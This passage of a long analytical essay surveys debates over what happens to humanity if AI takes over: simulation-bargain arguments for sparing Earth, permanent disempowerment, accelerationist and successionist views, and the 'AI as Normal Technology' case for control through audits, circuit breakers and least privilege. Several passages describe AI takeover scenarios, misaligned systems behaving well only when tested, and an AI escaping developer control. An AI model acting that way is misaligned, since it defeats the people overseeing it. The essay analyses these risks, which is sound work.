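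An AI that has just taken over the real world would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it gives to that. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and costs it one if it isn't, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare people when

10*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, when *q* > 1/11, or about 9%.

The AI would lose much more than a planet by delaying, but Matolcsi thinks the simulators could compensate it for that too. Even if aliens were competing for the same galaxies, he estimates the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million, so the simulators could offer the AI one part in 10 million.

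Soares had argued against weaker versions of this plan in 2022. In one, people ask the AI for half of the universe and use their half to run simulations that reward it. If the reward is 1% of the universe, the AI ends up with 51% by cooperating and 100% by refusing, so it refuses. Matolcsi avoids this problem by asking for only one planet and having civilisations that succeeded elsewhere reward the AI for it. Soares also argued that a well-designed agent ignores threats, since giving in invites more. Matolcsi agrees, and wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it exists.

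Soares also raises the harder-to-avoid objection that there is no obvious reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than, for example, the building of giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that a successful human civilisation would be the most obvious candidate to simulate Earth at this moment, and that his essay is evidence that some people intend to do it. But people would have to keep that promise after they were safe, and future people might care no more about it than an adult cares about a childhood vow to spend everything on comic books. The AI that won could also run simulations that rewarded young AIs for ignoring the offer. Nobody has a way to measure *q*, so we can't use the 9% threshold to judge whether the plan would work.

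Soares and Matolcsi then argued about how many successful civilisations there would be to rescue those that failed. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, random events split the world into branches, so people might succeed in only some of them. If success took 75 lucky coin flips, the successful branches would have only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one part in 4 × 10²². With 10²¹ stars to trade, their people could not secure even one star for those who failed. Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that this was far too pessimistic, because over decades a little quantum randomness changes which people are born. Soares accepted that 75 flips would probably be enough if they started 50 years ago, but pointed out that civilisations in branches that split off so long ago would have many other doomed worlds to rescue.

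After the two tried to agree on a bet, Soares withdrew part of his argument and conceded that the share of aliens who would keep such bargains was "not vanishingly small". He still sees the plan as selling people to aliens, who might want them as curiosities or for something stranger. He expects any resulting future to be weird rather than nice, and his best guess is still that people would experience "oblivion" after a takeover.

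The plan is also a bad deal on an impersonal view that values every planet equally, since successful civilisations give up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi supports it mainly because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He admits it would do little to stop an AI from killing people during the takeover.

Greenblatt gives trade more weight than care. In a later comment, he put the chance that AI systems would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people at 35%. He gave 75% to trade providing a sufficient reason, if the AI systems care about such trades and nobody pays more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

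1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

almost exactly his original 85%. But the 75% comes with conditions, and Greenblatt agrees that the two are correlated, since a world in which kindness is common would have both kinder AI systems and more buyers. Both points lower the total. He has become more pessimistic himself, and now gives a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity.

### Permanent disempowerment

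Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks that if advanced AI is built soon, people will most likely survive without power. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he gives about a 20% chance that people go extinct, a 2% chance that they get a significant part of the reachable universe, and perhaps a 1% chance that they are changed in ways they would reject on reflection. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment, in which people live well on a tiny share of the resources and can never get more.

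Nesov's argument also depends on AI systems caring slightly about people. He thinks learning from human writing might be enough for this. Most people would save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources, and AI systems might treat people the same way. He doesn't expect them to treat people as farmers treat animals, because farm animals suffer for the money they bring in and a superintelligence would have no use for people. It could also share its technology without using extra resources, so people could live about as well as physics permits within their small allowance of matter.

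Nesov's 20% is hard to compare with Greenblatt's 25% because Greenblatt's figure applies only if there is a takeover. Someone who gave takeover a 40% chance would get a 10% chance of extinction from it. The two also disagree about what counts as extinction. Nesov says a particularly stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. He would count this as survival, but Greenblatt would count it as extinction.

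Nesov's outcome, permanent disempowerment, is less fragile than one reader argued. The reader thought AI systems would let people die out if they valued them slightly less, and would share real power if they valued them slightly more. But an AI willing to spend a billionth of its resources could keep people alive, and it would have to become ten million times more generous to give them even 1%. Permanent disempowerment covers everything between those two levels. The lower end is still uncertain, because an AI in a hurry might not wait even a month to spare them.

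Nesov mainly objects to people treating this outcome as a success. It might be a success for someone with an ordinary lifespan, but advanced technology could let people now alive live for trillions of years and grow into much greater minds. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so a person whose share is fixed can never become as capable as the AI systems in charge. A small share will also run out sooner once the stars have burned out and energy becomes scarce. The size of a person's share therefore matters on a person-affecting view too, at least for people who would want to live that long or change that much.

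He concludes that humanity should be willing to wait, perhaps even 1,000 years, before building an AI that would compete with humans for nearly everything they could ever own. At Ord's estimate of how fast the reachable universe is shrinking, that delay would lose about one part in 5 million of it.

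## Accelerationists and the case for machine successors

Nesov would wait 1,000 years for a safe superintelligence, while accelerationists want superintelligence as soon as possible. Accelerationists disagree among themselves about whom it would be for. Market accelerationists expect machines to keep serving people. Effective accelerationists think that growth in intelligence and energy use is good in itself, even if the growth isn't human. Successionists think that machine successors could rightly replace humanity, and some are in no hurry. White supremacists who hope to speed up the collapse of society also call themselves accelerationists, as the philosopher Vincent Lê explains in *The no-human future* (2026), but their movement is unrelated to AI.

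### Machines that serve people

The investor Marc Andreessen gives the best-known statement of the market view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He also argues that most of technology's benefits go to its users, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create.

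Andreessen sees AI as the most useful invention yet. He thinks it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, so he calls deaths caused by a slowdown "a form of murder". Bostrom has tried to work out when preventing such deaths would justify the risk of going faster. Andreessen hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, spreading to other planets. He says people would stay in charge throughout, because "all the machines work for us".

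In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He wrote that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He also complained that people who fear AI never say what evidence would prove them wrong.

A system can pursue something without being alive. OpenAI's o1 model pursued the secret in its security test, whether or not it "wanted" to in any human sense. Andreessen has a stronger argument when he points out that evolution prepared animals, but not AI, to fight for survival. The pessimists reply that resources help with almost any goal, so a system could seize them without any instinct to fight.

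His argument about jobs has a similar gap. He says markets pay workers according to what they add to production, so technology that makes people more productive raises wages. By the same rule, if a machine can do someone's work for a cent an hour, nobody will pay a person more than that to do it. People would then have to live on what they own or on what others give them.

Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that artificial general intelligence had already arrived, around March 2026, according to *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (Hale, 2026). The term usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

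Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI, expects even more. He told the interviewer Liron Shapira in November 2026 that AI would be improving itself within a year, yet he put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" (he had earlier allowed 5% "on the high end"). He argues that no single system could take control of the future, because AI companies compete with each other and somebody has to pay for every data centre. He also gives a 5% chance that everyone will have exchanged their body for silicon by 2050, which he evidently doesn't count as doom, though many people would.

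### Bargaining instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI models, defends rapid progress even though he expects AI systems to have goals of their own. He thinks there will be many such systems and that none will be able to defeat all the others. He argues that they could get rich by selling their work and would gain little by robbing people, just as Jeff Bezos has little reason to rob someone on the minimum wage.

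Stealing from humans would also weaken the property rights that protect AI systems from each other. Each generation of AI will eventually become obsolete, so it has an interest in a rule that lets the obsolete keep what they own. Barnett compares people to pensioners, whose savings are safe even though their work is no longer worth much.

The political scientist James Fearon's model of war helps to show how far this protection goes. Suppose AI systems would win a war for everything with probability *p*. Fighting would cost them *a* and cost people *h*, both as shares of what is at stake. The AI systems can expect *p* − *a* from a war, and people can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. Both sides therefore do better with any deal that leaves people a share between

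1 − *p* − *h* and 1 − *p* + *a*.

A deal that both sides would prefer to war always exists, because fighting wastes resources they could have divided. But the deal may be very bad for people. If the sides are evenly matched and the AI systems would lose 10% of the resources by fighting, people could get up to 60%. If the AI systems would win 99.9% of the time while losing only 0.1%, people could get at most 0.2%.

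Rational parties may still fight if they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises or want something that they can't divide. Barnett doubts that any of these would apply. One critic accepted that the two sides could divide resources, but not that they could trust each other's promises. The AI systems would keep getting stronger, so they would lose less by breaking a deal each year. AI systems might also agree to split everything among themselves. Barnett doubts that they would unite against humans, because their goals would also differ from one another's. In human history, though, powerful groups have often dispossessed weaker ones while quarrelling among themselves.

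The timing of a deal between humans and AI systems also matters. Barnett has argued that people could be far richer than today with 0.01% of all resources. That share of the reachable universe is about 2 million galaxies, but the same share of the Earth's land is about 15,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Kuwait. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, 8 billion people would need about 4% of the land. Humans would therefore need their largest share at the start, when AI systems would want the Earth's resources for their own expansion.

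Barnett gives about a 5% chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction, assuming that AI at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of extinction if AI takes over, which would produce the same 5% if the chance of a takeover were 20%. So the two may disagree more about whether AI systems will take over than about what would happen to people if they did.

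They disagree more sharply about everything beyond the Earth. Greenblatt replied to Barnett that AI systems could keep people alive and happy and still lose nearly all of the future's value. He estimated that if the systems cared about nothing that people value, the future might directly hold about a millionth of the value that aligned AI could achieve. He allowed that trade with distant civilisations might recover perhaps a tenth of the total.

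Barnett rejects the assumption that value grows in proportion to resources. He would take a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe over a 10% chance of controlling 90%, although the second gamble offers about nine times as much on average. This preference is reasonable if, for example, value grows with the square root of resources, since the first gamble is then worth 0.99 × √0.01 ≈ 0.099 and the second 0.10 × √0.90 ≈ 0.095. But people who care about how many happy lives the universe contains have little reason to use a square root, because each life matters just as much to the person living it however many others there are.

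### Growth as the goal

Narayanan used to describe himself as an effective accelerationist ("e/acc"). He dropped the label within a year, partly because he found the movement's enthusiasm for replacing humans "icky". The movement's founders were the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, and the pseudonymous bayeslord. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) bases its case on physics.

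Living things capture energy that can do useful work and turn it into waste heat. Jezos and bayeslord claim that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter gets better at this. They see evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive ways of finding and using more energy. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and expect that minds will have to move into other materials to reach the stars.

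Accelerationists argue against central control using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If half of an economy grows at 1% a year and the other half at 3%, the average growth rate is 2% and the variance is 0.01² = 0.0001. The average therefore initially rises by 0.01 percentage points a year, as the faster half takes up more of the economy. If a regulator made everything grow at 2%, the average would stay at 2%.

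However, "fitness" here means only how fast something multiplies, so a tumour can be very fit. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe tends towards recycling her nutrients. Even if the doctor is right about that tendency, it is no reason to let her die. Defenders of e/acc sometimes answer that fighting the universe is pointless. If that were true, there would be no need for a movement to speed AI up, and if people can slow AI down, they can't use physics to decide whether they should.

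Energy use is a poor guide to value. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, but nobody thinks it is 20 trillion times as valuable. Complexity is also a poor guide, because one standard mathematical measure of it, the length of the shortest program that would produce a thing, gives random noise the highest scores. Even highly organised growth could be worthless. For example, automated factories might cover the galaxy, building ever more efficient self-driving cars with nobody to ride in them.

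Verdon does seem to value consciousness as well as growth. According to a reader's comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a good reason to hope AI won't kill everyone, but it supports his prediction only if markets reliably reward consciousness, which neither Verdon nor the reader has shown.

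Jezos and bayeslord credit the English philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen lists all three among his "patron saints", but Land never promised that the machines would work for people. Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", as d'Ancona recalls in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that commerce and industry amplify each other's changes, so change keeps accelerating, whereas a thermostat corrects changes to keep a room's temperature steady. Land calls the accelerating process nihilistic because it has no purpose except itself. In his account, it "grows in order to grow", and humanity is "its temporary host, not its master". Lê thinks that Land mainly wanted to attack human self-importance, and that Silicon Valley turned his philosophy into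 a promise of a better life.

Neither version of accelerationism includes a date. Jezos and bayeslord describe a "technocapital singularity" as a limit that civilisation approaches. Land thinks the time available for decisions keeps shrinking, so a public debate about acceleration probably starts too late to change anything.

### Machine heirs

Successionism is older than e/acc. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked forward to machines that would "share our goals and values" (quoted in You On AI Field Guide's *Mind Children*). He expected humanity to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and thought that a personal computer would have enough computing power for a human-level mind by 2030. If the machines did share human values, even Yudkowsky might not object much to the future they made. Moravec assumed they would, but pessimists think nobody knows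 how to build machines that do.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, argues that succession is inevitable because no single authority governs humanity, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents tend to gain power over time. He concludes that people should prepare for succession and welcome it. His argument supports preparing for succession but not welcoming it, because something can be inevitable and still unwelcome, as death is for most people.

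Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is helping to build superintelligence but rejects Sutton's conclusion. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He added that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path, the kind of coordination Sutton considers unlikely.

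The writer Daniel Faggella would accept only what he calls a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future. It would have to be conscious and keep extending what minds can do. Faggella doubts that today's race between companies will produce such a machine and wants governments to coordinate first. He shares Moravec's goal but, unlike Andreessen, would slow development to reach it.

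| View | Timing | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Market accelerationism | Human-level AI is already here, and more powerful AI should follow as fast as possible | People, their freedom and their control of the machines |
| Effective accelerationism | No date, but the sooner the better | Growing intelligence, in conscious minds of any kind |
| Successionism | Moravec expected enough computing power by 2030; Faggella would wait for a worthy heir | Human culture for Moravec; consciousness and growing abilities for Faggella |

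Most arguments about extinction from AI are about facts rather than values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the reasoning of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that speakers disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but Andreessen fits the pattern, since he and Yudkowsky both want people to survive. Evidence about how AI systems behave could in principle bring their views closer. The same evidence would not settle an argument with someone who thinks the right machines should replace people.

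### Human heirs would change too

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people hold machines to a standard their own descendants wouldn't meet. Hanson (2012), commenting on the paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, wrote that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat". The worry that they will be more powerful than us and want different things is one parents have always had about their children. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he urges people to let their artificial descendants choose what to become.

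Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, the extra fear is just favouritism towards our own kind.

Value drift, the gradual change of values over generations, can eventually replace most of what people care about today. Suppose people in each century keep 99% of the previous century's values. After 1,000 years they would have 90% of today's values, but after 10,000 years they would have 37%, and after 100,000 years only 0.004%. Settling distant galaxies would take far longer than 100,000 years. If drift continued at this rate, aligning AI with today's values would only postpone their loss.

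Katja Grace has suggested that humans keep some core values, such as caring about happiness, while the rest change. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which retells their exchange, Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. These differences are good evidence that values change, but not that they can become anything at all, because every society anthropologists have studied was made up of people with human brains. Hanson's case would be stronger if future people redesigned their brains.

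Some drift in values is also welcome. People who turned against slavery changed their values for reasons that many of their ancestors might have accepted after enough thought. A sudden change of rulers gives nobody the chance to consider such reasons. On a person-affecting view, whether AI kills everyone in 10 years matters much more than what people value in 10,000 years.

Superintelligence might also stop the drift. If AI systems held most of the power and acted to preserve a set of values, later generations probably could not overrule them. That would protect bad values as well as good ones, and a permanent regime that prevented cultural change might be worse than drift. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if nobody ever gains that much control. It weakens the case for treating alignment as a way to save the entire long-run future, but does not show that machine heirs would be as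 good as human ones.

### When an unaligned AI could be a good heir

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano distinguished two reasons to be glad if AI systems spread across the universe and get what they want. They might want what people want, or they might flourish in their own way and deserve to. Barnett's essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's remark that many people feel "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". Christiano disagreed. He thought these people were comparing AI to children, when they might as well compare it to corporations, which people also create but don't automatically wish well.

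Christiano also proposed a way to find a good successor. People could let intelligent life evolve in a simulation and hand over the future to a civilisation that would have done the same for others in humanity's position. He saw this as a possible fallback if aligning AI proved too hard.

On an impersonal view, the choice can be put simply. Let *p* be the chance that people succeed in aligning their own AI, and *s* the value of the heir's future as a share of what they would then achieve. If failure is worth nothing, people should hand over when

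*s* > *p*.

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might put *p* at 5%, and should then prefer an heir whose future would be only 10% as good. One reader objected that an heir we would be glad to have must already share our values, and so is aligned. But Christiano defined an aligned AI more narrowly, as one that tries to do what its operator wants, so a good heir could ignore its operators completely and count as unaligned.

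Human preferences are not a perfect standard either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists, and doubt that AI should follow human preferences.

Barnett goes further than Christiano, arguing in his essay that people undervalue unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser. Suppose unaligned AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious. On a utilitarian view, they would match humans in expected happiness if, assuming they are conscious, they produced 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as much happiness from the same resources. Barnett thinks that is possible, since their minds might be more efficient and most humans don't try hard to maximise happiness. Developers also train AI systems to be helpful, whereas evolution mostly selected for selfishness.

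He concludes that aligning AI might make little difference to total happiness in the long run, though he thinks it would clearly help people alive today. Critics answer that most of the happiness in a good future would come from deliberately creating happy beings. In their view, conscious AI workers matter less than whether the AI systems in charge care about anyone's happiness, and systems that did care would be partly aligned.

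The successors might not be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about "zombies", meaning highly intelligent minds with no experiences, because conscious minds would outcompete them. That would require consciousness to do something useful that an unconscious system couldn't do as efficiently, and they don't say what that is. Humans evolved consciousness, which is some evidence that it helps animals with human-like brains, but much weaker evidence that it would help computers. Soares, for one, doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would be conscious.

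Consciousness isn't enough to make a successor worthy, because the successor's experiences could be terrible. Pain helps animals survive, and competition between machines could favour suffering for the same reason. A galaxy full of efficient, growing and miserable minds would be worse than an empty galaxy, yet it would satisfy both of Faggella's conditions.

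## The case that AI remains a normal technology under human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines will take over from people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations in control throughout. Pessimists and successionists both think a machine takeover could happen, though they disagree about whether it would be bad.

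"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls AI normal in the sense that it is a tool whose effects depend on how people choose to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean that AI is minor, since they compare it to the Industrial Revolution and deny that they are AI sceptics. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, praised the label as clever but expected people to misinterpret it.

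### Why adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens slowly, as people and organisations start using the products and change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in methods speeds up without limit, because building products and getting people to adopt them would still take time. Suppose that inventing a method takes 3 years, building products takes 5 and adoption takes 20, for a total of 28 years. If AI research became infinitely fast, the total would still be 25 years.

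The main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Early figures for generative AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but only 0.5–3.5% of working hours involved using it. The same study estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies people got about a quarter more done while using it.

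Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because nobody could safely let them crash millions of times.

The argument is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can invent a system, build the product and be its first user. It can let AI write its code without first building a factory or finding customers. Adoption could therefore be fastest in the one industry where adopting AI would speed up AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation there to increase gradually, and they think the results would still reach everyone else slowly.

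Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls this view technological determinism. The obstacles can be removed, but someone has to do it. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them or finds a safe way to replace some with computer simulations.

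### Intelligence is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI adds to those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who work with it.

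Chess is an awkward case for this view because a player with a chess program can hardly do better than make whatever move it suggests. The view therefore depends on how many important jobs turn out to be like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at many other tasks because so much depends on chance. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

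Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that very capable systems will gain a lot of power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining that much power.

### Audits, liability and limits

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that people must either trust an AI's judgement or approve everything it does. They argue that approving every action would waste most of the benefit of automation, so reviewers would start to approve actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win.

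Engineers already use many methods to keep automated systems under human control. Auditors can test a system before its release and periodically afterwards. Circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a set threshold, as they halt trading in a market crash. The security rule of "least privilege" gives each system only the access its task requires, so an AI that books flights might see a calendar but not the payroll. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible.

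Companies may need some pressure to use these methods. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms once competed by neglecting safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability imposes that cost directly, while inspections and certification help to expose bad practice. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The outcome was worse for social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to give AI dangerous powers.

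Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same gradual process to catch misaligned systems. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Pessimists reply that this would catch a foolish system, but not one that behaved well because it knew people were testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internals, and better AI helps them detect deception.

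That may work, but it is a prediction about unfinished research. Systems can also behave unexpectedly before anyone adopts them, as OpenAI's o1 model did in its security test.

The writer Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but is more worried than they are about risk. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A misaligned AI that escaped its developer's control wouldn't have to wait either, so slow adoption offers little protection against either threat.

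Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would target. Governments could pay for AI to search the software of hospitals and power grids for weaknesses, and could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The two prefer this to restricting AI itself because rivals can match the best models within months, and because restrictions would concentrate AI in fewer hands, which worries them more than a rogue superintelligence does. On this view, the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would worsen the dangers that Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously.

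### Why they hardly ask what would survive

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a particular moment when AI goes from assisting people to replacing them. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. The set of valuable tasks therefore keeps changing, and AI may never automate all of it.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after that. They compare their position to that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they think people will have time to plan the next stage when they get there.

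Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of democracy. They think these harms are unlikely to end humanity, though the harms could make life worse for billions of people and leave control with a small minority. They don't discuss what share of the reachable universe people would get.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper compares it to the risk of asteroid YR4 hitting the Earth in 2032, which astronomers in early 2025 put at about 2% until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

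In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor refuse to put a probability on disaster from AI, because they see no similar past events or precise models to base one on. They describe only what they consider the median outcome. A person who gave AI takeover a 20% chance could agree with them about the median and still think takeover was the most important problem in the world.

### The work that remains

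If AI remains a normal technology, people would mostly tell AI systems what to do and check that they did it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factory workers already spend much of their time monitoring and programming machines. Truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers, all of which will be harder to automate than motorway driving. Deciding exactly what an AI system should do also takes work, as it does when paying someone else to write software.

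In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) expects jobs to change radically but says no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. He advises people to develop judgement, taste and other skills that complement AI, instead of rushing to get rich before their skills become worthless.

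One critic found this hard to reconcile with an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that such a system would be close to artificial general intelligence, whatever it was called. The executive would still be formally in charge, like a chess player who moves the pieces but lets a program choose the moves.

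Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control because badly supervised AI makes too many expensive mistakes. This incentive lasts only while human supervision prevents more mistakes than it causes. If AI became more reliable than its human supervisors, a company could save money by removing them, and only regulation would stop it.

### What 2026 overtook

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at leading AI companies and had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results make several of the essay's claims about capability outdated, but they don't show how fast the rest of the economy will change.

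| Claim in the 2025 essay | Type | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on real software engineering appears modest | Capability | Overtaken |
| Unreliability is a major barrier to useful AI agents | Capability | Overtaken for much software work |
| AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks | Capability | Much weaker after the results in mathematics |
| AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people against their interests | Capability | Untested by code or proofs |
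| Large economic effects will take decades | Adoption | Still stands |
| More human work will consist of directing and checking AI | Adoption | Still stands |

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis. In May 2026, they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92, because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google had not released the code. But they agreed that evidence was mounting that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. In November, Kapoor and colleagues said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

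Narayanan and Kapoor now draw the line between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't easily tell whether a research question was worth asking. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The two researchers call this early evidence from two case studies, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models. If the agents start to pass, the line will have to move again.

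The claims about adoption have held up better. Thompson noted in 2026 that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this, but someone who expected a fast takeoff might have too, since on that view the biggest changes come only after AI has automated AI research.

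Narayanan also said in his 2026 talk that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. The blogger oliviahelens (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it isn't evidence against its argument.

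### A later date read as a refutation

Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange because their argument had never depended on any one model being weak. People who adopted it for that reason had probably misunderstood it.

Kokotajlo had said that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, the scenario he co-wrote. That November, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, drew a much bigger conclusion from this change in one forecast. He wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that artificial general intelligence was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was".

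Marcus believed the scenario had influenced the White House through podcasts that accepted it with little dissent. Vice President JD Vance had mentioned it by name. According to Marcus, the senior policy adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been misled. Marcus concluded that the country had based its AI policy and much of its economy on a fantasy, and that it should rethink both.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo making the much milder claim that his timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now "a bit longer still". His new estimate was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

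The scenario used 2027 because it was the most likely single year, which doesn't mean the event would probably happen by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of the event happening by the end of that year is only 25%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. Moving that halfway point to 2030 would make an early arrival less likely without ruling it out.

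Marcus had criticised the scenario when it first appeared, and he may have had good reasons to doubt it. But one forecaster, Kokotajlo, moving his estimate by a few years was a poor basis for telling a government that it could relax. A year later, Kokotajlo expected AI research to begin accelerating itself in 2027.

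## Losing control without a takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in charge of AI because badly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes what could happen once human supervision is no longer profitable. In its account, people could lose the ability to decide their collective future even if every AI system did what its owner asked and deceived no one. This could happen because companies, governments and individuals would each have good reasons to hand a little more of their work to AI.

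### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

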